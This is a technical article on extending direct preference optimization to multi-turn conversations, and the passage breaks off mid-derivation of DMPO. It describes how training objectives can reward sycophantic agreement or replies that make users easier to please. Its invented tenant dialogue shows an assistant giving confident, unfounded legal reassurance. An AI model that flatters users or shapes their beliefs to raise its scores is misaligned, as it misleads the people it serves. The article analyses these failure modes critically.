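# Direct preference optimization for whole conversations: comparing replies, segments and full dialogues

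## How direct preference optimization works, and what a conversation adds

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between pairs of outputs. A person or another model reads two replies to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure then used to train chat assistants. RLHF first trains a separate reward model to predict which replies people prefer, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce replies with high predicted scores. DPO replaces both steps with training on a single classification loss.

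The open training recipe of Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, still includes a DPO stage. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) worked with that recipe in *TurnWise*.

The original derivation of DPO covers a single reply. A conversation contains many replies, and the user responds between them, with beliefs, mood and wishes that may change along the way. Since 2024, researchers have extended DPO to conversations, some by comparing whole conversations and others by comparing parts of them. What they compare and how much of the conversation the judge sees influence which effects on the user the training rewards.

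### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of two outputs, the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$, and the text $x$ that both answer. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues used 170,000 conversations between people and an automated assistant, which the AI company Anthropic had released publicly. Each transcript ends in two alternative replies, with a label for the one a human preferred. So $x$ can hold a long exchange, but the two sides of the pair differ only in the last message.

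Learning from such labels requires some account of where they come from. DPO borrows one from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which ranks items from paired comparisons. It assumes that every reply has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

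where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Two replies with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of 1 wins about 73% of comparisons, and a lead of 3 about 95%.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 points to both replies leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by an amount $f(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone, and the derivation below uses this equivalence.

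The model also assumes that a single score underlies every label. The label is the same whether a judge picks a reply because it is accurate or because it is soothing.

### The objective: high reward, close to the reference policy

In this literature the policy $\pi$ is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over replies. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen earlier copy, usually the model as it stood after ordinary fine-tuning on good examples. RLHF and DPO share one objective:

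$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over the policy's own replies, of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

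A learned reward is accurate only on text similar to the data it was learned from. Without the penalty, the policy can move away from such text and find odd replies that score higher than they should. It can also collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

### Deriving the DPO loss

Fix one prompt $x$. Since the KL term is itself an average over the policy's replies, the objective is the average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into a minimization, and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

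$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)} \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution. It takes the reference policy and scales each reply up or down according to its reward, but the resulting values need not add up to 1. Their sum is the partition function,

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

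and dividing by it produces a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimize is now $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, the reference policy and the reward, so changing the policy does not affect it. The KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

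This formula is hard to use as it stands, because $Z(x)$ sums over every text the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues read it backwards instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first logarithm is the log-ratio of the reply, and multiplied by $\beta$ it serves as an implicit reward. The second term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, is hard to compute, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference $r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$. Both replies answer the same prompt $x$, so the term is the same in both rewards and cancels.

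What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can read off the two models. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown $\pi^*$, choose its parameters so that the observed labels become as probable as possible, and the result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\, \log \sigma\big( \beta\, [\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l)] \big), \qquad \ell_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

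where $\ell_\theta(y)$ is the log-ratio of a reply and the average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over the preference pairs.

A small example shows the cancellation. Suppose only two replies exist, the reference policy gives them probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, their rewards are 0 and 1, and $\beta = 1$. Then $Z = 0.6 \cdot e^0 + 0.4 \cdot e^1 \approx 1.687$, and the optimal policy gives the two replies probabilities of about 0.356 and 0.644. Their log-ratios are $-0.523$ and $0.477$. Each is lower than the true reward by $\log Z \approx 0.523$, so their difference is exactly 1, the same as the difference between the true rewards.

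The partition function cancels only when both replies share the same $x$. Over several turns, the winning and losing conversations soon have different histories, each with its own partition function, so the cancellation fails. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) starts from this problem.

### The loss in numbers

Whole replies have tiny probabilities, so programs work with their logarithms. Suppose the reference policy gives the winner a log-probability of $-42$ and the loser $-38$, so the loser is likelier at first. Partway through training, the policy gives them $-40$ and $-41$. The winner's log-ratio is $-40 - (-42) = 2$ and the loser's is $-41 - (-38) = -3$, so the winner leads by 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original paper, the scaled lead is 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.622$, the loss for this pair is $-\log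 0.622 \approx 0.474$. At the start of training it was $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, because the policy and reference were identical and every log-ratio was zero.

Each training step raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's. The step is weighted by $\beta$ times the sigmoid $\sigma$ of the loser's scaled lead over the winner. Here the sigmoid is $\sigma(-0.5) \approx 0.38$, down from 0.5 at the start. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly get a larger weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without the weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

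If the policy instead gives the two replies $-43$ and $-44$, the log-ratios are $-1$ and $-6$, the lead is again 5, and the loss is again 0.474. Yet the winner has become *less* likely than it was before training. This often happens in real training runs. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) explains that the log-ratio, averaged over the reference policy's own replies, equals minus a KL divergence and so cannot be positive. Practitioners often fine-tune the reference policy on the winners first. The winners are then typical of what the reference policy writes, so their log-ratios have to fall on average as the policy moves away from it. DPO teaches the policy a ranking, and the probability it takes from both replies can go to text that no judge compared.

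The original experiments were still encouraging. GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries of forum posts better than human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. For dialogue, the researchers trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters and tested it on single exchanges, so no user ever replied to the model. DPO was the only computationally efficient method to improve on the replies that people had preferred in the dataset. It roughly matched sampling 128 replies and keeping the one a reward model scored highest, which takes far more computation.

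### A conversation as a decision process

The usual mathematical description of an agent that acts repeatedly is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, and the next state depends, perhaps randomly, on that state and action alone. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, put multi-turn interaction into this form for models that solve mathematics problems with the help of a code interpreter. The same form fits a conversation with a person:

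- The state $s_t$ is the history, everything that either side has written so far.
- The action $a_t$ is the assistant's next message.
- The user's reply $o_t$ then arrives, and the new state is the longer history $s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t, o_t)$.

From here on, "turn" means one assistant message together with the conversation history it answers, and "trajectory" means the whole conversation, including the user's replies.

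A conversation adds randomness through the user, who may answer the same message in different ways. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) described writing a single reply as a decision process too, with the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. But there each step only appends the chosen token, so the action fully determines the next state. A code interpreter is nearly as predictable, because the same program gives the same output. Xiong and colleagues warn that their loss for whole trajectories is biased when the response is random, as a user's is.

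Much of the data called multi-turn doesn't capture how a model's reply changes the rest of the conversation. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, separates static evaluation, where the history is fixed in advance, from interactive tasks, where the model's reply changes what it will read next. Preference datasets are mostly static. *MUSIC* (2025), a paper on reward models for conversations, observes that their pairs often differ only in the final turn.

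Graf and colleagues went further and built conversations in which the user does not react to the replies at all. They generated each user message independently from a seed question, joined the messages into a conversation, and put the seed question with its preference pair at the end. Their test compares a model's answer at the end of a conversation with the same model's answer to the same question asked alone. After DPO without multi-turn data, Olmo 3 7B's end-of-conversation answer won 35.0% of these comparisons; adding 10,000 of the synthetic conversations raised the figure to 41.2%. So part of models' weakness in conversation is difficulty answering well after a long history, and training can reduce it even with conversations in which the user never reacts.

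### What the history leaves out about the user

The conversation history contains the user's words but not the user state, meaning what the user believes, wants and feels at that point. *Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who writes, "I've been taking the new medication for two weeks". That person may be worried about side effects, confidently tracking progress, or quietly thinking of stopping, and the right reply differs in each case.

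Formally, one can still use the conversation history as the state. Anything the history doesn't reveal about the user then appears as extra randomness in the user's replies. For example, an anxious patient and a confident one with the same history share a state, so their different answers look like chance. The policy has to treat them alike until one of them writes something that tells them apart.

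Researchers who explicitly model the user's hidden state disagree about how much it can change. In *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the user a fixed hidden goal, which the assistant can discover but not alter. In one of their tasks, a language model plays a student who knows a whole mathematics problem and reveals it bit by bit. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) lets the hidden intent change between turns as users add conditions or revise old ones. Luo and colleagues go furthest, since in their model the user's next state depends on the assistant's last action, and their system chooses its actions partly by predicting that effect.

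Their version seems the most realistic, particularly for the health counselling they study, which often aims to change the user's readiness to act. It also creates a problem that a fixed goal avoids. If the assistant's messages help shape the user state, a score that depends on the user's reactions can rise either because the assistant served the user well or because it made the user easier to please. A training objective has an influence incentive when it tends to reward replies for changing the user in ways that raise the score.

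### Three kinds of pair

An invented conversation shows what researchers can compare. A tenant asks for a checklist for moving house, and the assistant supplies one. She then mentions that her landlord wants her out by Friday and asks whether she has to go. The assistant says that he has no right to do that and that she should ignore him. Relieved, she says she will stop packing, and the assistant says that sounds sensible. She thanks it, and it wishes her a good evening.

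In a better version, the assistant responds to the question about Friday by asking whether she has received anything in writing. She finds a letter from two months ago. The assistant explains that the notice may well be valid and that a tenants' advice line could check it. She is upset, but asks how to reach an advice line, and the assistant tells her.

A turn-level pair consists of two replies to the same history, which here ends with her question about Friday. "Ignore him" is the losing reply, and the question about written notice is the winning one. This is ordinary DPO with a conversation as the prompt, so the partition function cancels and the loss is computed only on the two replies.

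A trajectory-level pair compares one whole conversation with the other. The loss sums the log-ratios of all the assistant's messages in each conversation. The user's messages stay in the history but are not included in the sum. Training on this pair makes the good question and the good explanation more likely, but it also makes the goodbye in the losing conversation less likely, even though nothing was wrong with it. The checklist has no effect on the loss because it appears in both conversations after the same history, so its log-ratios cancel. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026), which trains a tool-using model this way, acknowledges that such supervision is coarse. Collecting pairwise preferences over long conversations is also often impractical, according to *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025).

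A segment-level pair lies between the two. A segment is a run of consecutive turns from a trajectory. Here it might begin at the question about Friday and cover two assistant messages on each side of the pair, leaving out the checklist and the goodbye. Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) proposed segment-level pairs in *SDPO* for simulated characters that negotiate and cooperate with one another.

### Loss scope and label horizon

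Descriptions of these methods often don't distinguish between two choices, the loss scope and the label horizon. The loss scope is the set of turns whose probability the training loss raises or lowers. The label horizon is how much of the later conversation the judge considers when choosing the winner. The two can differ, so a loss on one reply can be paired with a judgment that also covers later turns.

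The judgment can cover much more of a conversation than the loss does. In *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024), the REFUEL method samples two replies to the same history, continues the conversation to its end from each, and scores the two finished conversations. It then uses the difference in scores to train the model on the two replies alone. (The loss is a regression rather than the DPO loss, but it uses the same log-ratios.) The reverse is also possible. Xiong and colleagues compare whole trajectories, and one scoring rule they discuss rates each step separately and gives the trajectory the rating of its weakest step. If people supply those ratings by checking whether each step is sound, each judgment covers a single step while the loss covers the whole trajectory.

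| | Judge rates the reply or step by itself | Judge rates the finished conversation or solution |
|---|---|---|
| Loss covers one reply | DPO on dialogue data, Rafailov and colleagues | REFUEL, *Regressing the Relative Future* |
| Loss covers several replies | Step ratings combined over a trajectory, an option in Xiong and colleagues | Segments, Ma and colleagues; whole trajectories, *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* |

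For the user, the columns matter more than the rows. In the tenant example, a judge who reads only the two replies about Friday can't see her reaction, and will probably mark down a confident legal assurance given without any facts. A judge who reads to the end sees that the tenant is relieved in one conversation and upset in the other, but how this affects the label depends on what the judge scores. If the judge scores satisfaction, "ignore him" wins, and a turn-level loss will teach the model that reply as readily as a trajectory-level loss would. The question about written notice wins if the judge scores whether she ended up knowing where she stood, and by a wider margin than if the judge had seen only the reply.

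## Comparing single replies within a fixed conversation history

The commonest way to apply DPO to conversations is with turn-level pairs, two candidates for the assistant's next message. OpenAI's guide *Direct preference optimization* requires this format: the preferred and non-preferred messages must each be the last assistant message. (OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. Existing customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on the company's community forum.)

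Hugging Face's *Data Utilities* describes an open-source function that takes two full transcripts and treats their longest common opening as the prompt. If the transcripts differ only in the last message, this produces an ordinary single-reply pair. If they diverge earlier, everything after that point, including the user's later messages, becomes part of the preferred and rejected responses.

The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) says that its multi-turn pairs differ only in the last turn to avoid ambiguity about which conversation is better. If earlier replies also differed, one conversation might have the better second reply and the other the better fourth. Last-turn pairs also take less work to label, since nobody has to compare two long transcripts.

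### One dialogue, many training examples

Training only on the last reply leaves most of a long conversation unused. *ENGGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use every reply when training EngGPT2, an Italian and English model from the technology company Engineering Group. Each conversation already used for fine-tuning is split into $n$ training examples, one for each of its $n$ assistant messages, each with the full history up to that point. Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B then write the pair of candidate replies.

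With the DPO loss, the total for one conversation would be

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\ell_\theta(a_t^w \mid s_t) - \ell_\theta(a_t^l \mid s_t)\big]\Big),$$

where $s_t$ is the recorded history before the assistant's $t$-th message and $a_t^w$ and $a_t^l$ are the winning and losing candidates for that message. Every turn has its own partition function $Z(s_t)$, which cancels within that turn's pair. (Ciarfaglia and colleagues use a variant of the DPO loss called APO, but build the examples in the same way.)

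The tenant's first conversation, in which the assistant tells her to ignore her landlord, has four assistant messages and so gives four examples. The third example starts after she says she will stop packing. Its history still contains the bad advice, because the winner from the second example doesn't replace the recorded message. The third example can therefore teach the model to correct an earlier mistake, for instance by asking, before she stops packing, whether she has received anything in writing. The histories still differ from those the trained model would produce, a mismatch that REFUEL addresses.

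Covering every turn matters because training on one reply has little effect on the next. Kong and colleagues, who proposed segment-level pairs in *SDPO*, found that applying DPO to the first reply of a segment hardly changed the probabilities of the later replies.

Comparing single replies takes more computation because each example repeats the conversation so far. Suppose a conversation has eight exchanges of 500 tokens each. The full transcript is 4,000 tokens long, but the eight examples, one for each reply, contain 500, 1,000, 1,500 tokens and so on, 18,000 in all. The model must also process a winner and a loser for each example. Ciarfaglia and colleagues had to halve the maximum example length, from 32,000 tokens to 16,000, because pairs roughly double the memory needed.

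After this stage, EngGPT2's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, rose from 50.7 to 57.3, and its score on the 2026 AIME mathematics competition rose from 53 to 70. Neither test involves a conversation, so these gains provide little evidence about whether preference training on every reply improves dialogue.

### Pairs for spoken conversation

*Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Arora, Tian and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of dialogue. Its system takes in speech, writes a text reply and then speaks it. The training data came from Switchboard, about 300 hours of telephone conversations between people. At each turn, the system generated ten text replies to the recorded conversation up to that point. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, rated each reply from 0 to 10 for coherence, relevance and fit with the preceding dialogue. A separate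 metric, AutoBLEU, checked for repetition.

A reply could be the winner in a pair if it scored above 6 and wasn't repetitive, and the loser if it scored below 5 or repeated itself too much. These rules gave 51,100 pairs.

The researchers made another 114,600 pairs in which the winner and loser have the same words but differ in audio quality, intelligibility or emotional tone. For tone, the winner is the recording most similar to how the person in the original call spoke, so the label rewards imitating that speaker regardless of how the tone affected the listener.

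Training on the text pairs raised the average rating from 6.18 to 6.33 and reduced the share of replies rated below 5 from 10.2% to 7.1%. These ratings came from a smaller, related model to the one that labelled the training pairs, so the two may share some preferences. The voice pairs had larger effects on the qualities they targeted. For example, training on audio quality raised an automatic estimate of naturalness from 2.16 to 3.06.

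The same approach works for a system that speaks in two-second blocks while still listening. The judge rates the finished reply, and the loss adds up the log-probabilities of its blocks. The rating rose only slightly, from 5.95 to 6.00.

Some of the trained system's replies were coherent but did not move the conversation forward. In one call, a speaker began to describe a problem they had when they went into teaching. The other person in the original call replied, "What grade were you teaching?" At the same point, the trained system replied, "Yeah, I think that's true." Arora and colleagues suggest that language-model judges may encourage such safe, generic replies. The short label horizon probably also contributes, because the judge rates a reply before anyone has responded to it, and asking which grade the speaker taught is useful mainly for the answer it prompts.

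### Treating the first answer as the winner

Generating and rating candidate replies takes time. Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, avoid both steps by taking both replies in a pair from the same conversation. The assistant's immediate answer to a user's message is the preferred reply, and its next answer, written after the user has spoken again, is the rejected one. They applied this rule to 26,621 conversations between a student and a tutor, all written by GPT-4o, and obtained 65,606 pairs.

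They reason that the immediate answer addresses the question more directly, while the later one stays on the topic but is less to the point. This is often true simply because the later answer responds to a different question. In one of their examples, a student asks how classical conditioning works. The preferred answer explains Pavlov's dogs. The rejected answer congratulates the student on understanding the association and then explains extinction, which the student only asked about in the next message. A model can learn from this pair to answer the current question, but it learns little about what makes one answer to that question better than another.

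In a more troubling example, a self-described total beginner asks how to balance chemical equations, and the tutor lists the general steps. The student says that this seems like a lot of complicated steps, so the tutor works through the reaction of hydrogen and oxygen. The rule labels the list of steps the winner and the worked example the loser, even though the student's complaint suggests that the worked example would have been the better first answer.

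Feng and Pilanci acknowledge that their rule is a heuristic for directness in short, factual dialogues, not a general way to label preferences, and they used it on only one of their four datasets. In a survey of 107 people, answers from a model trained with DPO on these pairs received 28.8% of the votes, compared with 16.6% for ordinary fine-tuning and 39.1% for the paper's new training method. The pairs seem to teach something useful, but the survey used isolated questions such as "What is a sonata?", so it can't show whether the model responds well to a student who is still confused.

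### TurnWise: measuring the gap and training on it

Graf and colleagues tried to separate conversational ability from general ability. Their benchmark, TurnWiseEval, takes instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard test of single replies, and puts each one at the end of a conversation with up to eight user messages on related topics. Every user message makes sense on its own, so a model could ignore the history and answer only the last message. GPT-4 wrote the assistant's earlier replies, so every tested model gets the same history.

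The benchmark has two scores, both based on comparisons by GPT-4.1:

- TurnWiseEval-Self is the comparison with the model's own answer to the instruction alone. A score below 50% means that the history makes its answers worse.
- TurnWiseEval-Absolute compares the answer at the end of the conversation with GPT-4's answer to the instruction alone, after correcting for length. The ordinary AlpacaEval score uses the same instructions without the history, so the difference between the two scores is another measure of the gap.

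Of the ten models tested, only Qwen 3 8B exceeded 50% on the Self score, with 53.2%. GPT-5 Chat scored 40.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 47.6%. Generally more capable models did not reliably score higher. Olmo 3.1 32B was much better than Olmo 3 7B on single replies but had the lower Self score, 34.0% against 38.9%.

To build training data, the researchers read more than 200 real conversations and found two common patterns. Some users keep refining one request, and others explore a topic through follow-up questions. The synthetic conversations imitate these patterns with paraphrases of a seed question and related questions. In a second kind of data, called self-talk, a language model plays the user and responds to what the assistant has written by changing an instruction, asking for clarification or building on new information.

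A stronger model writes the winning final reply and a weaker one writes the losing reply, for example Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, so no judge compares them. Olmo 3 uses the same rule for the 10,000 multi-turn prompts among the 259,922 in its DPO data. Because larger models tend to write more, it also limits the difference in length between winner and loser to 100 tokens in these pairs. Otherwise the model being trained could learn that longer replies are better.

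Graf and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 7B with DPO on different mixtures. All scores are percentages:

| Conversations added to the single-turn preference data | Self | Absolute | AlpacaEval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 35.0 | 37.4 | 42.8 |
| 10,000 synthetic | 41.2 | 39.1 | 43.8 |
| 10,000 synthetic and self-talk | 40.9 | 38.7 | 44.9 |
| 20,000 synthetic and self-talk | 44.2 | 43.4 | 44.7 |
| 10,000 synthetic and self-talk, cut to one turn | 38.9 | 38.6 | 50.1 |

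The largest mixture raised the Self score by 9.2 points and reduced the gap between the Absolute and AlpacaEval scores from 5.4 points to 1.3. It left scores on tests of knowledge and instruction-following almost unchanged. The 12% improvement in the paper's abstract comes from ordinary fine-tuning, which raised the Self score from 30.1% to 42.9% but lowered both of those test scores by about 5 points.

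The last row of the table is a control with the added conversations cut to a single turn. This truncated data still raised the Self score by 3.9 points, about two-thirds of the 5.9-point gain from the full conversations, and the Absolute score was practically the same with or without the longer histories. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from extra chat data of any kind. Graf and colleagues cite the remaining difference as evidence that the histories help too. The truncated data also left a much wider gap between Absolute and AlpacaEval, 11.5 points against 6.2, but mainly because single replies improved so much. The control covers only the 10,000-conversation mixture, so the larger gain from 20,000 conversations could come from the longer histories or from the extra chat data. Each figure also comes from a single evaluation run.

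The scores don't depend heavily on the quality of the history. When GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 wrote the earlier assistant replies, the DPO models' Self scores fell by only 1.5 to 2 points, and the models ranked in the same order.

Other evidence also suggests that multi-turn histories have modest effects. *AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, found that they added only 0.7 to the second-turn score on MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, and nothing on single-turn tests. Preference training without attention to later turns may also widen the gap between first-turn and second-turn scores. In *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the original Llama 3.1 model scored 1.04 points lower on the second turn than on the first. The drop was 1.45 points after fine-tuning alone and 1.48 after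 DPO, so DPO can't be the main cause of the increase, although the paper suggests that it commits the model too firmly to its first answer.

### What last-turn pairs can't teach a judge

Last-turn pairs can teach a reward model to choose the next reply, but they also don't determine how a reward model for whole conversations should compare conversations with different histories. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an amount added to both sides of a pair cancels. If both sides always share a history, adding 10 points to every conversation in which the user became angry early on would not change the training loss.

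*MUSIC* addresses this problem with pairs that differ over several turns. The researchers cut an existing conversation at a random point and continue it twice, for up to five turns, with Gemini 1.5 Pro playing both the user and the assistant. In the winning version, the assistant answers the user normally. In the losing version, it invents a request that resembles the user's but means something different, then writes a good answer to that request. The transcript omits the invented request, so the assistant's replies are fluent but keep slightly missing the user's point. Feng and Pilanci's losing replies are often faulty in the same way, but in *MUSIC* the user responds to each faulty reply and the two histories diverge.

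The researchers added 31,000 of these pairs to about 73,000 from a standard dataset and trained a reward model on the mixture. They tested it by using it to choose among two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the resulting conversations to those produced with a reward model trained without the new pairs, and the advantage generally grew with the number of candidates. Accuracy on RewardBench, a mostly single-turn test, also rose from 85.7% to 87.2%.

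Gemini played the user, wrote the training conversations and judged the results, so the experiment can't show that people would agree with its judgments. The winner is the version in which the assistant answered normally, regardless of how the simulated user reacts, even if the user in the other version ends up better informed.

### What the comparison rewards about the user

When two replies answer the same history, they also face the same user. Whatever the user believes or feels at that moment is the same for both. Suppose a judge's score for a reply has three parts: the value $v(s)$ of the user's present state, the quality $q(s,a)$ of the reply itself, and the judge's forecast $\hat{F}(s,a)$ of how the reply will affect the user later. The difference between winner and loser is

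$$[q(s,a^w) - q(s,a^l)] + [\hat{F}(s,a^w) - \hat{F}(s,a^l)].$$

Both replies follow the same conversation history, so the value of the present state cancels, and the model isn't rewarded or penalized because the user was already cheerful or angry. A reply's effects on the user's later state count only through a forecast made when the pair is labelled, and that forecast may be wrong or missing. Arora and colleagues' judge rates coherence, relevance and fit with the dialogue, none of which requires a forecast. When the preferred reply comes from a large model and the rejected one from a small model, nobody makes a forecast for the individual pair, though the larger model's replies may be better on average.

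Training on every reply doesn't fill this gap. Suppose a judge gives the question about the tenant's written notice 5 points, because it answers nothing yet, and gives a general summary of eviction law 6. The assistant could follow the question with a specific answer worth 9, while its best reply after the summary is worth 6. The question leads to the better conversation, 14 points against 12, but the turn-level label favours the summary. The next turn's pair can't correct this, because it compares two replies to whichever history the dataset contains, without crediting the earlier message that led to them.

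Ignoring a reply's effect on later turns also removes one incentive for the model to influence the user. A reply that makes the user easier to please may raise the scores of all later replies, but it raises both scores in each later pair equally, so training doesn't reward the model for making the user easier to please.

The model can still learn to please the user in the moment. If the judge favors agreement, "that sounds sensible" will be the preferred reply when the tenant says she will stop packing. Over many turns, such replies could make her more confident in a false belief, and no label would measure that change.

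A careful judge might foresee the harm and choose a correction, but the judge sees only the same text as the model and may have to guess how a reply will affect the user. For example, if someone writes that they have been taking a new medication for two weeks, a brief "good, keep going" may be harmless if they are confident but harmful if they are hiding a worry about side effects. The judge can't tell which is the case from the text.

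## Comparing whole conversations: ETO and DMPO

Unlike a turn-level label, a comparison of whole trajectories can credit a reply for what it makes possible later, because the label depends on how the entire exchange went and the loss covers every message the model wrote. Researchers first developed this approach for agents, which are language models that carry out a task step by step on a website or in a game. The website or game responds to each action in place of a user, and a program scores the finished attempt, so nobody has to read and compare two long transcripts.

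### ETO: pairing failures with expert solutions

In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) proposed exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO). It starts with ordinary fine-tuning on expert trajectories. The resulting agent then attempts every training task once. ETO pairs each attempt with the expert's trajectory for the same task, labels the one with the higher final score the winner, and discards ties. After training on these pairs, the agent can make new attempts for another round.

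The loss is the DPO loss with the log-ratios of the agent's messages added up over all turns. Let $\ell_t$ be the log-ratio of the message at turn $t$, counting from 0. For a winner with $T_w$ turns and a loser with $T_l$ turns,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ETO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\, \log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1} \ell_t^w \;-\; \beta \sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1} \ell_t^l\Big).$$

Song and colleagues tested ETO in three simulated environments. In WebShop, the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description. In ScienceWorld it carries out elementary science experiments, and in ALFWorld it does household tasks. Expert trajectories average 4.9 turns in WebShop, 14.4 in ScienceWorld and 10.1 in ALFWorld.

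Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 63.1 out of 100 on WebShop after fine-tuning, and ETO raised the score to 67.4. On unfamiliar variations of the ScienceWorld tasks, ETO raised the score from 53.0 to 65.0. The reinforcement learning algorithm PPO was unstable by comparison. On familiar ALFWorld tasks, it reduced the score from 60.0 to 22.1, while ETO raised it to 68.6.

Repeating the process soon stopped helping. Scores in WebShop and ScienceWorld fell from the third round on, and in ALFWorld only the first round improved the score. Song and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since every round uses the same tasks and expert trajectories. ETO also depends on a competent starting agent. Without expert data, training the untuned model on pairs of its own attempts reduced its WebShop score from 17.9 to 12.5.

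One experiment compared pairs of whole trajectories with pairs of single steps. The agent followed the expert up to some step and chose the next action itself, and the final score determined whether that action was labelled good or bad. With the same training settings as ETO, training on these single-step pairs reduced the WebShop score to 8.3. Gentler settings gave 62.8, slightly below fine-tuning alone, and mixing both kinds of pair gave 64.3. Song and colleagues suspect that the final score measures a single action inaccurately, so the result may reflect poor labels more than any weakness of single-step comparison.

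ETO's labels are coarse too. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the method treats a failed attempt as wrong from its first action, although many attempts go wrong only halfway through. Kong and colleagues, who proposed segment-level pairs in *SDPO*, later tested ETO on social dialogue.

### When the partition function fails to cancel

ETO treats the whole trajectory as one long output, so it has a single partition function, which sums over all possible trajectories for a task. This function depends only on the task's instruction, which the winning and losing trajectories share, so it cancels.

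This is exact if the agent's actions determine the environment's responses, because the actions then determine the whole trajectory. A user can reply to the same message in different ways, which creates a bias that the next section examines.

Shi and colleagues start instead from a separate reward for each turn, as reinforcement learning usually does. Applying the DPO formula to every turn gives

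$$r(s_t, a_t) = \beta\, \ell_t + \beta \log Z(s_t),$$

so each history has its own partition function. Summing over each conversation and subtracting the loser's total from the winner's leaves the unwanted term

$$\beta \sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1} \log Z(s_t^w) \;-\; \beta \sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1} \log Z(s_t^l).$$

The two terms for the first turn cancel because both conversations open with the same history, but later terms generally don't. In the tenant example, after the replies about Friday, the tenant in one history is relieved and has stopped packing, while the other history includes a letter from two months ago. The partition functions for these two histories need not be equal, and computing the difference is impractical.

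### Deriving DMPO

Direct multi-turn preference optimization (DMPO), the method that Shi and colleagues propose, changes what the penalty for drifting measures. Ordinary DPO penalizes a policy for writing different messages from the reference policy after a given history. DMPO compares the policies' occupancy measures, which also take account of how often each history arises:

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} w_t\, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi), \qquad w_t = \frac{\gamma^t}{1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}}.$$

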